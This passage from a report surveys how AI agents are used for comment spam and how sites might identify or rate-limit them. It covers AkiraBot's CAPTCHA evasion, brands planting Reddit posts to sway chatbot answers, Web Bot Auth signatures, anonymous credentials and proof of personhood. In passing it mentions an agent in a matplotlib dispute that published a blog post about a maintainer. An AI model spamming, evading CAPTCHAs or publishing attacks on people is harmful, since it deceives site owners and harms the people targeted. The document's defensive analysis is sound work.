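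Spam had returned to its old volume by the second half of March 2009, about four months after the shutdown, according to Google figures in Hines (2009). Google's researchers suspected that spammers were building their new networks to survive another such shutdown.

Internet providers can take a more lasting measure against hijacked PCs by blocking port 25, the numbered channel mail servers use to pass messages to one another. Most home computers don't need it, because a mail program logs in to a mail service and sends through a different port. With port 25 blocked, a hijacked PC can't deliver spam directly to strangers' mail servers. It has to use a mail account, where the mail service can count the messages and stop them. The few people who run a mail server at home have to ask for an exception or use another service.

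Comment spam travels over the same ports as ordinary web traffic, so a provider can't block those ports without cutting its customers off from the web.

### What an agent's operator has to buy

An operator running agents in bulk may buy access to a model, cloud browsers, home internet addresses and CAPTCHA answers. AkiraBot used most of these. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered AkiraBot Evades CAPTCHA to Spam 80,000 Websites* lists three CAPTCHA-solving services and several proxy hosts. Every known version of AkiraBot also used one of two OpenAI keys, which identify a customer's account.

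OpenAI disabled the key after SentinelLABS alerted it, TechSpot reports. OpenAI was well placed to notice the campaign earlier, because it received the requests for all the messages. But a disabled key, like a lost domain name, is easier to replace than a lost bank, because a spammer can open another account under another name unless the provider checks its customers carefully.

Model companies also find some abuse themselves. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had banned the operators of a commercial influence campaign. They had used Claude to decide when about a hundred fake social media accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. Influence campaigns differ from comment spam, but the same method would work for spammers.

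A company that rents out browsers could see even more, since its computers open the pages and fill in the forms. It could limit how many sites a new customer posts to each day, which would hardly affect someone whose agent books flights. A spammer could still move to a less careful company or run the browser at home.

Companies that sell residential proxies control the home IP addresses that make an agent look like an ordinary visitor. *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that their software comes hidden in cheap streaming boxes, digital picture frames, phone apps and pirated games. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026) points out that some people knowingly install it for a little money but may not realise what strangers do with their connection.

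In the largest recent action against such a company, on 2 July 2026, the FBI seized hundreds of domains linked to NetNut, a proxy service owned by a Nasdaq-listed company. Google and others helped. Krebs (2026) reports in *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* that security firms had connected NetNut to a network of at least two million compromised devices. Customers used the devices mostly for abusive traffic such as mass scraping, advertising fraud and account takeovers.

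Whether this made spam more expensive depends on how quickly other sellers replace the lost addresses. Wes (2026), in *NetNut/Popa was a capacity disruption, not just a botnet takedown*, warns that the same capacity could return through resellers and other brands. Muncaster (2026), in *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services*, covers a report that puts the number of American connections used by proxy services at 20 million. Even if every device in NetNut's network had been on a separate American connection, the seizure would have affected only a tenth of those connections.

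In the invented example from earlier, an agent's post earned a profit of 1.5 cents before the cost of an address, and one address allowed 29 posts a day. The spammer would break even if an address cost 43.5 cents a day, over four times the ten cents assumed. A seizure that doubled the price would reduce the spammer's profit without ending the campaign.

### Models without a provider

Pressure on model companies has a limit, because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can run such an open-weight model on their own computer, so no company sees the requests or can cut off a spammer by disabling an API key.

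For comment spam, the objection that banned spammers can switch to free models is largely right. AkiraBot needed only a short sales message, which a cheap model could write and a free one can now write too. Bans by commercial providers may matter more for long browser tasks, if the best models for them stay behind paid services.

A spammer who runs a model at home still has to reach the site from IP addresses it will accept, open accounts there and pass any phone check. A spammer with something to sell also needs a way to take payment, and the merchant account is probably still the hardest of these to replace. For spam that sells nothing, IP addresses and phone numbers are the main chokepoints left, and spammers can buy both cheaply.

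### Spam written for chatbots

Some spammers now seek a place in chatbots' answers instead of high search rankings. Brands plant posts on Reddit for this purpose, a strategy that Tech Brew's *The front page of the internet has an AI slop problem* calls answer engine optimisation. Google, which reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year for training data, has also ranked forum posts higher in its ordinary search results.

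The older chokepoints hardly affect this kind of spam. A brand may sell a legal product and take payments through a respectable bank, and nofollow has no effect when a post names the product without linking to it.

An equivalent of nofollow for AI answers would therefore have to label text rather than links. A forum could mark posts from accounts it had little reason to trust, and AI companies would have to preserve the mark when they copied the page. In 2005, nofollow needed the support of only three large search engines. Many more companies now train models, some of them on old copies of the web that would lack the label.

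The label would also be more useful for a chatbot that looks up pages while answering, because it can skip a post as soon as the forum marks it. Once a model has been trained on the post, the post's influence is hard to remove.

Deciding what the label should do is harder still. Google could ignore a link and still index the comment's text, but a chatbot has only the text to use. If it ignored every marked post, it would lose many of the honest opinions that make Reddit useful. It could instead read marked posts for information but give them less weight as recommendations.

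Suppose 30 long-standing members recommend one kettle and 40 accounts opened last week recommend another. A chatbot that counts mentions will suggest the second kettle. If each new account counts for a tenth as much as an old one, the first kettle wins by 30 to 4. But the second kettle's manufacturer could regain the lead by buying 31 trusted accounts. At the $0.90 each from the earlier example, they would cost about $28, which is very little for a place in a chatbot's answers.

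Forums could do more by telling AI companies which posts they have removed and which accounts seem to work together. Reddit already looks for "artificial hype", as Hutchinson reports, and could share what it finds. It would be telling the AI companies that pay for its data which parts not to trust, but they should want to know, because planted recommendations make their own answers worse.

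## Signed identities for AI agents

A site needs a way to recognise the assistants it wants to admit, and putting pressure on spammers' suppliers doesn't provide one. Most bots that declare themselves do so in the User-Agent header, a line in each request that names the visitor's software. Anyone can copy that line, so a spammer can pass a script off as Googlebot by changing a few characters.

The line can also affect how pages display. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that an agent using the Chromium browser may need to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, even though it is also meant to be distinguishable from other visitors.

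A site can check a bot's name against a list of IP addresses that its operator publishes. But addresses may change, and other services may share them, as Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) notes. An agent on rented cloud servers uses addresses that belong to the cloud company. Its operator could buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the block may have a bad record from a previous owner. The operator could also agree a password with each site, but this is practical only for a few partners, not for the whole web.

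### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth lets a bot prove its identity with a signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on it. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and their text became the group's official draft in September 2026. It applies RFC 9421, an existing standard for signing web requests, in these steps:

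1. The operator generates a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can only check them.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed place on its own domain.
3. For each request, the agent chooses which parts to sign. These must include the name of the site it is visiting and the Signature-Agent header, which says where the directory is.
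4. The agent adds the time, an expiry time and a code that identifies the key, then signs everything with the private key.
5. The site fetches the directory, finds the matching public key and keeps a copy for later requests.
6. The site checks the signature and the expiry time, then decides what to do with the request.

A company such as Cloudflare can carry out the last two steps for the sites it protects. In simplified form, a request from an assistant posting a comment might look like this:

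```
POST /threads/42/reply
Host: forum.example
Content-Digest: (hash of the comment)
Signature-Agent: assistant.example
Signature-Input: "@authority" "@method" "@path"
                 "content-digest" "signature-agent";
                 created=1796472000; expires=1796472060;
                 keyid="key-7"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: (the signature itself)
```

"@authority" stands for the site's name, here forum.example. Because the signature covers that name, the forum can't reuse the signature to impersonate the assistant on another site. The two long numbers are times in seconds, so this signature is valid for one minute. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures be valid for at most 24 hours.

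The agent signs more of this request than the draft requires. If it had signed only the site's name and the Signature-Agent header, anyone who saw the request could attach the signature to a different comment on the same forum until the signature expired. Signing the method, the page and a hash of the comment prevents that, though someone could still resend the identical request.

A site can stop signed requests from being reused by requiring a nonce, a number the agent uses only once, and refusing any nonce it has already seen. According to *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare doesn't check nonces and instead recommends that signatures expire after about a minute.

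### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the sender held a key from the directory named in the request. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show who operates the agent or whether the agent is harmless. A forum that knows which company owns assistant.example can hold that company responsible, but a signature from an unfamiliar domain only lets the forum recognise the same visitor next time.

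The forum also has to store each key together with the directory it came from. Suppose a spammer's agent first signs as spam.example, and the forum saves its key. The agent then returns with the same key but names assistant.example in the header. If the forum looked up the key without checking which directory it came from, it would accept the signature and blame the assistant for the spam. The assistant's operator couldn't detect this, because the forum would never fetch the real directory.

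A stolen private key is harder to deal with. The operator can delete the matching public key from its directory, but sites will keep accepting the thief's signatures until their stored copies of the directory expire. In the draft's sample directory, a copy lasts 86,400 seconds, so the thief could keep using the key for up to a day after the operator deletes its public match. A shorter lifetime would reduce the risk but make sites fetch the directory more often.

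When a site can't reach the directory, Meunier and Major advise treating the request as unverified rather than invalid, since the operator's server may be down. They also caution that a missing signature isn't evidence that the sender is a bot or is hiding anything, because most requests are unsigned.

### The agent card

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that operators also publish a card describing the agent, since a signature doesn't describe it.

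| Entry on the card | Example | What a site could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | A support email address | Ask the operator to stop a faulty agent |
| Trigger | "Fetcher" if a user asked for the visit, "crawler" if not | Treat assistants and crawlers differently |
| Purpose | Text and data mining | Compare it with the site's own rules |
| Expected rate | 10 requests a second on average, 100 at most | Notice when the agent exceeds it |
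| robots.txt rules obeyed | "Allow" and "Disallow" | See which of the site's instructions the agent follows |

A contact address would have helped Scott Shambaugh in the matplotlib dispute, but all these entries are optional, so an operator who wants to stay anonymous can leave the address out.

The card is also only the operator's own description, though a site can check some of it. If the card states an average rate of ten requests a second, that comes to 864,000 a day, so a site that receives two million from the agent in a day can tell that it has exceeded its stated rate. The site can't check the stated purpose, because it can't observe what the operator does with the pages.

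### Who signs, and where the drafts stand

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent is the best-known agent that signs its requests. Cloudflare has accepted signatures in its Verified Bots programme since July 2025. Its *The age of agents* describes a separate list of signed agents, which operators apply to join through a form. The hosting company Vercel also checks signatures. There seems to be no public figure for the share of agent traffic that is signed.

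The standard is late. The working group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, set April 2026 as the date for sending the specifications for approval. The signature draft became a working-group document only on 1 September, and its status page showed that it had not yet been sent for approval. The agent card is still a proposal by its three authors.

Disagreement about the goal may have contributed to the delay. When the IETF discussed the idea in Madrid in July 2025, Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare presented the case for replacing User-Agent names and address lists (IETF, 2025). By November, several participants wanted the group to define the problem before discussing solutions. According to the minutes of that month's meeting (IETF, 2025), the chairs skipped the detailed proposals to go back over the background, and one of them, David Schinazi, said that perhaps they had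 "jumped the gun".

The IETF (2026) allotted 40 minutes each on its July agenda to the signature draft and a rival proposal, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026). The rival proposal would let sites limit bots without linking a request to a particular sender.

### What happened with email

At the November meeting, John Levine said the debate felt very similar to the one about email spam, where reputation systems are still imperfect after three decades. Email had the same weakness as the User-Agent header, because a sender could write any address in the "From" line. Three standards now deal with different parts of this problem.

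| Standard | How it works | What a pass proves | What a spammer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | A domain lists the servers that may send its mail | The message came from a server on the list of the domain in its return address, which readers seldom see | Pass with their own domain and write a bank's name in the "From" line |
| DKIM | The sender signs the message with a key whose public half is on the domain | A holder of the domain's key signed it, and the signed parts haven't changed | Sign with their own domain under the bank's name |
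| DMARC | The receiver compares the "From" domain with the one that passed SPF or DKIM | The domain that the reader sees authorised the message | Register a new domain, perhaps one that resembles the bank's |

DMARC also lets a domain's owner ask receivers to reject failing messages or send them to the spam folder. Web Bot Auth is closest to DKIM, since both use a signature and a public key on the signer's domain.

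None of the three standards keeps spammers out, because a spammer can set up all of them on a domain that costs a dollar. Spammers adopted SPF early, and in 2004 the email security company CipherTrust reported that more spam than legitimate mail was passing SPF checks.

Authentication still helped because it let filters tie a reputation to a stable name. Suppose a shop sends 10,000 honest emails while a spammer sends 90,000 with the shop's address in the "From" line. If a filter scores senders by address, 90% of the mail from the shop's address is spam, and blocking that address would block the shop's honest emails too. If the shop signs its mail and the filter scores only signed messages under the shop's name, the shop keeps a clean record. The spammer can also sign, but only under another domain, which soon gets a bad record.

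From February 2024, Gmail required anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to its users to set up all three standards. These senders also had to offer one-click unsubscribing in marketing mail and keep the share of messages that users reported as spam below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time. In April, Gmail began rejecting some mail that didn't comply.

Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024. This shows that large mail providers can make senders authenticate their mail. Spam didn't necessarily fall by 65%, because a spammer who began to sign messages would also disappear from the count.

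The limit on complaints applies to signed spam as well. Someone sending 5,000 messages a day reaches it with 15 complaints. A spammer can then move to a new domain, but new domains, like new forum members, have to earn trust first.

### Giving agents a reputation

A forum could score signed agents in much the same way, using its moderators' deletions instead of complaints. If it has deleted two of an assistant's 1,000 posts, it can publish the next one without review. If it deletes half of an agent's posts, it can hold new ones for review or block the agent. The forum can do this even if the agent uses new IP addresses every day.

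Most forums would receive too few posts from any one agent to judge it. If 10% of an agent's posts are spam, a forum that receives five of its posts has a 59% chance of receiving no spam. A hundred such forums would receive about 50 spam posts between them, easily enough to identify the problem if they share their records.

The IETF working group won't supply that shared record, because its charter excludes tracking or assigning reputation. The charter also excludes defining a standard vocabulary for describing a bot's purpose. Some other organisation therefore has to collect the reports and decide what they mean.

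A signed agent's good record, like a forum account's, doesn't guarantee future behaviour. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) describes an agent that behaves well for six months, then behaves differently because its operator changes its business model. The signature remains valid throughout, so sites have to keep watching signed agents. This conclusion holds even though Prosopo sells bot detection and benefits from it.

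### Many users, one key

A signature identifies an agent service, not the person using it. If an assistant has 10,000 users on a forum and 50 of them are spammers, blocking its key to stop them would also shut out the other 9,950. If all users posted equally often, only 0.5% of the assistant's posts would be spam, so the spammers would benefit from the good record the other users had built.

Signatures partly solve the earlier problem in which 1,000 forum members shared an assistant with ten IP addresses. The forum can now recognise the assistant and raise its total allowance from 290 posts a day to 29,000. But the forum still can't limit each member to 29 posts a day, so one busy user could take most of the allowance.

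Giving each user a separate key would fix this, but Meunier and Major warn that it would let sites track that user. The working group's charter also excludes authenticating end users. The operator usually knows which customer sent each request, so a forum can report the spam to the operator and ask it to act. This works if the operator responds to reports and values its reputation more than the customer's fee.

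Some agents also reach a site through another company's service. When an agent uses a rented cloud browser, its operator and the browser company can both sign the request, and the site sees both names. The signatures don't prove that the operator authorised the browser company to act for it. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker propose that platforms carrying many companies' agents name the company behind each request in the existing Forwarded header. The site could then block one company without blocking the whole platform, but it would have to trust the platform to give the right name.

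### Abusers who don't sign

Most spammers have no reason to sign. Prosopo expects ticket scalpers and CAPTCHA-solving services to keep using real browsers and residential proxies to look like people. Signatures therefore don't make these visitors any easier to detect.

Signatures can reduce the harm that detection does to honest agents. In the earlier example, a site that blocked all automation turned away 300 assistants acting for customers. If 240 of them sign and the site recognises and admits them, it turns away only 60. The site could then use a stricter detector on unsigned traffic without losing the 240, though the detector would still misclassify some people.

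A spammer who decides to sign can register a domain and publish a key within minutes. Nothing in the draft prevents an operator from abandoning one address for another, because Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest bots that want sites to recognise them. A forum should therefore not give an unfamiliar agent more freedom just because it signs its requests.

### One company's list

Cloudflare already has much of what a shared reputation system needs, because it sees traffic to the more than 20% of web domains that use its network. Lee and Becker call the threat of losing trusted status across all of them "a deterrent with teeth". To become Verified, an operator has to describe its bot honestly and not abuse the access it gains. Lee and Elmore write that Cloudflare tracks how known bots behave and removes the status from those that abuse it.

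Losing its status is a serious threat to an assistant with paying customers, who have a good reason to switch to a competitor if it can no longer open one site in five. Someone who registered a domain yesterday for a single spam campaign loses almost nothing, just as a spammer loses almost nothing when a new forum account is banned. The deterrent therefore works best on companies that already had a reason to behave well, though it might make them supervise their customers more closely.

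The objection is that a private company then decides which agents count as trustworthy. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts the signatures but criticises Cloudflare's programme. At the time, operators had to apply, comply with Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare removed inactive bots. Nemethi calls this both quality control for customers and gatekeeping for the wider web. A volume requirement is particularly hard on new agents, which may need access to sites before they can attract users.

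Participants in the November IETF meeting made similar objections. Daniel Gillmor feared that the main result would be a fast lane for well-resourced providers, while the contest between sites and other bots continued. Alissa Cooper wanted the group to focus on independent operators without much money, since commercial ones would manage anyway. Even Nottingham, who had made the original case for signatures, acknowledged that reputation builds up and could concentrate bot traffic among a few operators.

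Gillmor also gave an example of a good bot that needs to stay anonymous. *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products, might want to check what price a shop shows to an ordinary visitor. If its bot had to identify itself, the shop could show it a lower price or turn it away. No reputation system would solve this, because the shop would be blocking the bot for doing its job well.

Cloudflare has since made its process more open. Laxman reports in *BotBase for Operators* that bot operators had compared submitting a bot to a "black box", and that annual submissions had grown about sevenfold since 2023. Since August 2026, operators have been able to see whether Cloudflare has accepted their bot and, if not, why. Software now checks the bot's claimed identity, and staff review only the doubtful cases. A rejected operator can correct its entry and resubmit it, but Laxman describes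 no appeal to anyone outside Cloudflare.

Each site owner still decides which bots to admit, as Laxman stresses, but many owners will never change the settings, and Cloudflare's tools block unverified bots by default. Cloudflare's classification therefore determines whether an agent is admitted to many sites whose owners made no decision about it.

The standard doesn't depend on Cloudflare. Any site can fetch an operator's key, and Guerreiro and colleagues' proposal would let anyone publish a registry of agent cards. Mail server owners can already choose among several competing lists of this kind, including Spamhaus's. But Gmail and Yahoo were able to impose their 2024 rules on bulk senders everywhere, because few senders could do without those readers. Cloudflare could gain similar power over agents even if rival registries exist.

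A forum can limit its dependence on any registry by keeping its own record of signed agents. If an unlisted agent signs its requests, the forum can hold its first few posts for approval, as it would for a human newcomer, and relax the check if those posts are good. A small developer could then earn trust without Cloudflare's approval, but only one forum at a time.

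## Anonymous credentials and proof of personhood

A forum can use a signature to identify the company that runs an assistant. But to limit each of the assistant's users separately, the forum must be able to recognise them, which also lets it track them. Anonymous credentials are meant to solve this problem. They are cryptographic tokens that prove a fact about their holder, such as "this user still has posts left today", without revealing the holder's identity.

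### Two out of three

In April 2026, Cloudflare argued that a site needs to know how a visitor behaves more than whether the visitor is human. Proof that a visitor is human doesn't show a shop whether a request is part of an attack, or a publisher whether a crawler sends back enough readers to justify the load.

The main difficulty is holding bad visitors accountable without identifying everyone else. This problem underlies Cloudflare's trilemma, in which a system can be only two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable.

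| Pair | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised and anonymous | An open comment form | Accountability, because a blocked spammer can return under another name |
| Decentralised and accountable | A "Log in with" button | Anonymity, because the login company learns which sites its users visit |
| Anonymous and accountable | A support group whose coordinator checks members' papers once and gives each a single pseudonym | Decentralisation, because everyone depends on the coordinator |

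The comment form fits the trilemma well. The login button fits less well, since any site can add one but a few large companies run the best-known ones. Cloudflare knows of no widely used system for the last pair. The closest precedent it offers is the certificate system behind secure websites, in which the companies that issue certificates must follow shared rules and face consequences for breaking them. However, that system holds websites accountable rather than their visitors.

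The trilemma is better read as a description of existing systems than as a law, because Cloudflare doesn't prove that the three properties are incompatible. It hopes to combine them, although it admits that it doesn't yet fully know how.

### How Privacy Pass works

Privacy Pass is the part of this work that sites already use. Cloudflare has accepted its tokens since 2019 and now handles billions a day, mainly for services that hide their users' IP addresses. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, divide the work among four roles. The client is the visitor's software, the attester checks something about the client, the issuer signs tokens, and the origin is the site that accepts them. A visit to a forum might go like this:

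1. The client tries to post, and the forum asks for a token from an issuer it trusts.
2. The client satisfies the attester, for example by solving a CAPTCHA or showing that it runs on a genuine device.
3. The issuer signs a token without seeing the token's number.
4. The client sends the token to the forum, which checks the signature and makes sure nobody has used the token before.

The company that runs an AI assistant could be the attester. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) gives 100 tokens per user per hour as an example of a limit. A company that let its users have too many tokens would risk losing the issuer's trust.

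The third step relies on a blind signature, which works a little like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. An example with small numbers shows why nobody can trace the token. As in Dwork and Naor's square roots, each calculation keeps only the remainder, here after division by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power of 3, which gives back the original number.

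1. The client chooses 19 as its token number and 2 as a disguise. It calculates 19 × 2³ = 152, which leaves a remainder of 20, and sends 20 to the issuer.
2. The issuer calculates 20⁷, which leaves a remainder of 26, and sends back 26.
3. The client divides by its disguise and gets 13, the signature for 19.
4. The forum calculates 13³ = 2,197, which leaves a remainder of 19, so the signature is valid.

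The issuer has seen 20 and 26, while the forum has seen 19 and 13. They couldn't link these pairs by comparing records, because a client with the token number 23 and the disguise 4 would also have sent 20. Every usable token number has some disguise that produces 20, so the issuer's record fits all of them equally well. Real keys have more than 600 digits, which keeps the issuer's secret safe.

The mathematics hides only the token, so the forum still sees the visitor's IP address. If a client fetches a token and uses it a second later, the timing may also identify the client. Davidson and colleagues note that some set-ups therefore need a service such as Tor, which conceals where a connection comes from.

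### Credentials for repeated use

Each Privacy Pass token works only once. A client that wants to make 1,000 requests needs 1,000 tokens, which add about 500 kilobytes of traffic with the most common kind of signature. The client also can't safely use the same token at two sites, because the sites could compare the token's number and learn that they had the same visitor.

A more serious limit for spam control is that nobody can cancel tokens already issued. If a spammer with 100 tokens posts an advertisement with the first, the forum can delete the advertisement, but the other 99 tokens remain valid because the forum can't tell which later tokens come from the same spammer.

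Two newer designs each address part of this. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) replace the stack of tokens with one credential that the client can show a fixed number of times. The IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (2026) requires that nobody can link these uses to one another or to the issuing of the credential. For each use, the client combines its secret with the site's name and an unused number within the limit. Reusing a number at the same site produces the same code, so the site can refuse the second request. The code is different at another site, and the client has its full allowance there too.

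Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work like a prepaid card with a hidden balance. To make a request, the client gives up its current credential and proves that it holds enough credits. The site then returns a new credential with the credits for that request deducted, without learning how many are left.

The client does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The client can prove that a hidden balance isn't negative by showing that it consists of valid binary digits. A balance of 12, for instance, is 8 + 4, or 1100 in binary. The proof shows the site that such digits exist without revealing them.

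ACT lets a forum deduct different numbers of credits for different comments. For example, it might deduct one credit for an ordinary comment and ten for a comment with a suspicious link. A new user who starts with 20 credits could then post 20 ordinary comments or two with suspicious links. The forum can also cut someone off by keeping their old credential and not returning a new one.

| | Privacy Pass token | ARC | ACT |
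|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per issue | One | A fixed number at each site | Until the credits run out |
| Several requests at once | Yes, with several tokens | Yes | No, the client has to wait for its change |
| Can the site cut the holder off early? | No | No | Yes, by withholding the change |

Cloudflare suggests using an ARC credential to get started at each site and an ACT credential after that. A site would still have to judge each comment quickly, because once it has returned the change, it can't find that user again, even if a moderator discovers an hour later that the comment was spam. A forum could hold back the change until a moderator had read the comment, but honest users would then have to wait too. This matters less on a forum with named accounts, where the moderator can ban the account.

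ARC credentials and single-use tokens both take little computing time. In Cloudflare's tests, a server needed about 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC credential for 1,000 uses and 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 single-use tokens of the faster kind. Checking each use took 0.74 milliseconds with ARC and 0.057 with the tokens. A server that both issues and checks them would therefore need about 741 milliseconds for 1,000 comments with ARC and 156 with single-use tokens.

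The current versions of ARC and ACT pose a bigger obstacle to an open system because they require the issuer and the site to share a secret key. A credential from Cloudflare would therefore work only at sites that use Cloudflare. Versions that let any site check a credential are possible, but they need more computing.

### Admitting bots without naming them

Rescorla and Barnes apply these tools to bots in their July 2026 draft, the rival to the signature proposal. Like Daniel Gillmor at the IETF meeting, they worry that sites will block bots that inconvenience them, such as one that looks for discrimination by employers or landlords, or one that tracks police activity. Their Anonymous Bot Authentication works in four steps:

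1. The operator registers with an anchor, an organisation that vets bots. The anchor might require a registered company, a domain name or a $100 payment. It then gives the bot a signed endorsement.
2. When the bot reaches a new site, it proves in zero knowledge that it holds an endorsement from an anchor the site accepts. The proof includes a code that depends on the endorsement, the site's name and the current period. If the bot asks the site for a second credential in the same period, the code will be the same and the site can refuse.
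3. The site, or a company working for it, issues an ACT credential with a usage limit.
4. The bot spends this credential as it makes requests.

The site learns that an accepted anchor has vetted the bot, but not which bot it is.

| What a site can do | What a site gives up |
|---|---|
| Limit each bot's requests | Blocking or admitting a particular bot by name |
| Require vetting, or payment for access | Auditing what a particular bot has done |
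| Tell vetted bots from unknown ones, even at a shared IP address | Building a record of one bot's behaviour over many visits |

With anonymous credentials, a forum loses the record of an agent's past posts. Under Web Bot Auth, it could use that record to relax its checks after an agent's first few good posts. Without it, the forum has to rely on the anchor's judgement, and if one anchor's bots send too much spam, it can only stop accepting that anchor's credentials, which also shuts out all the anchor's honest customers.

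Rescorla and Barnes list three kinds of misuse. Bots that visit different sites can exceed their limits by sharing unused allowances. An operator can get several credentials for the same bot if registration is cheap. Patterns such as password testing are also harder to see because a site can't link one request to the next.

Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, put the effect of multiple endorsements in a formula. If an abuser can make X requests before a site revokes a credential and holds E endorsements, the total is

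X × E.

An abuser who gets 20 spam comments past a forum before losing a credential can therefore post 100 with five endorsements.

A fee for each endorsement may deter spammers less than it seems to, because one endorsement works at many sites. In the invented example, an agent earned 1.5 cents per post and could post 29 times a day on each forum, so it earned at most 43.5 cents a day per forum. A spammer who posted on one forum would need 230 days to recover a $100 fee. On 100 forums, the spammer would recover it in less than three days. A forum that cut the bot off in the meantime couldn't warn the other 99, because it wouldn't know which bot to name.

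MoLE, which the Anonymous Bot Authentication draft builds on, comes from engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare. It also covers agents that act for a user. The agent uses the user's own credential, so a site that blocks the agent also blocks the user. This would solve the problem of the 1,000 forum members who share one assistant, because the forum could give each member a separate limit of 29 posts a day without being able to track them from site to site.

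None of this is ready to use. Rescorla and Barnes warn that their design has not yet had significant security analysis. The MoLE draft has only a placeholder for the section on how sites could report abuse to anchors. The IETF has opened a mailing list for MoLE but has not formed a working group.

### Who counts as one person

The credentials described so far can prove whatever an attester checks. Proof of personhood is evidence only that an account belongs to a real human who is distinct from the other account holders, ideally without revealing that person's name.

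*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for such a credential. An issuer gives each person at most one, and the person can use it under a different pseudonym at each site without anyone being able to link the pseudonyms, even if the sites and the issuer work together. The scheme relies on the paper's claim that AI can't pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. Enrolment therefore needs a physical step, such as the office visit required for a passport.

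Passkeys don't meet the first requirement. A passkey is a secret key that a phone or password manager stores and unlocks with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. It lets a site check that the same key holder has returned, which protects accounts from theft, but one person can create a new passkey for every new account. Adler and colleagues make the same point about hardware security keys, phone numbers and email addresses, which aren't scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to different people.

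Government identity comes closer, because states already try to give each citizen one passport or tax number. But sites that ask for a photo of a document learn far more than they need, and AI can now fake such photos. Adler and colleagues would rather governments issued an anonymous credential based on the document. British Columbia already issues something similar.

World ID, from a cryptocurrency project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, uses iris scans instead. A person visits a device called an Orb, which scans their irises to check that they haven't already enrolled. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes how zero-knowledge proofs can keep the holder of an iris-based credential anonymous. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, the app became available in those countries in October 2026, but users still need an Orb to prove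 they are human.

World is trying to make the credential useful in many places. Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that money from the token sale will help expand World ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World also launched tools for banks in October.

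### What a limit per person would change

Limiting each person to one account would make it much harder for one person to pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. Under a limit of 29 posts a day per address, the spammer with 1,000 home connections could make 29,000 posts a day. If the forum applied the limit to each person instead, the spammer could make only 29, and would need the credentials of 999 other people to reach 29,000 again.

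A ban would also last, because the spammer's new account would carry the same pseudonym at that forum, which could then refuse it. Friedman and Resnick wanted permanent pseudonyms like these to remove the main reason for treating newcomers badly. A forum wouldn't need an 85-day probation to stop spammers from starting again.

The limit would probably be slightly looser in practice. Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no government or company controls who can take part. If a forum accepts three issuers, one person can have three accounts, and 1,000 accounts require 334 people instead of 1,000.

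The spammer can also pay those people. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if people can secretly lend their credentials, much as CAPTCHA farms did. In the earlier example, a spam campaign made $1.10 in profit from each account before the forum banned it, so a spammer targeting one forum could offer a lender up to that amount. But the pseudonyms are unlinkable, so a ban on one forum doesn't affect the others, and a credential used on 100 forums would be worth up to $110 to the spammer.

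Many people would be tempted to lend out their credentials for a monthly payment, especially if they never planned to visit the forums where the credentials would be used. Adler and colleagues propose that credentials expire, or that holders prove from time to time that they still control them. These measures would work well against theft and outright sale but less well against lending, because a lender who is paid monthly can also turn up for a monthly check.

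The credential also doesn't show who writes the posts. A verified person can hand the account to an agent, just as they can after passing Reddit's human checks. Adler and colleagues accept this, but point out that someone who runs a single fake profile does less damage than someone who runs hundreds. That is true of fake votes and mass advertising, but limiting each person to one account helps less when a brand needs only a few believable recommendations, since 40 employees could supply 40 verified accounts.

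World has turned such delegation into a product. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes software that lets a verified person pass their World ID to an agent, so that sites can see a unique human is behind it. World first offered it to developers in March 2026 and later opened it to individuals. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* lists OpenClaw among the supported agents. OpenClaw also ran TomWikiAssist and the agent in the matplotlib dispute.

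In that dispute, such a credential would have let GitHub suspend the agent's operator without knowing his name, and he couldn't have returned with a new agent under the same credential. But Scott Shambaugh still wouldn't have known whom to ask to take the blog post down. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants to sue an agent's operator has to be able to identify them.

### Privacy and exclusion

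The broadest privacy objection is that sites will ask people to prove more about themselves once it is easy to do so. Cloudflare raises this objection to its own work. A token that now proves its holder has solved a CAPTCHA could later prove that the holder has an Apple or Google account, and sites could then exclude anyone without one.

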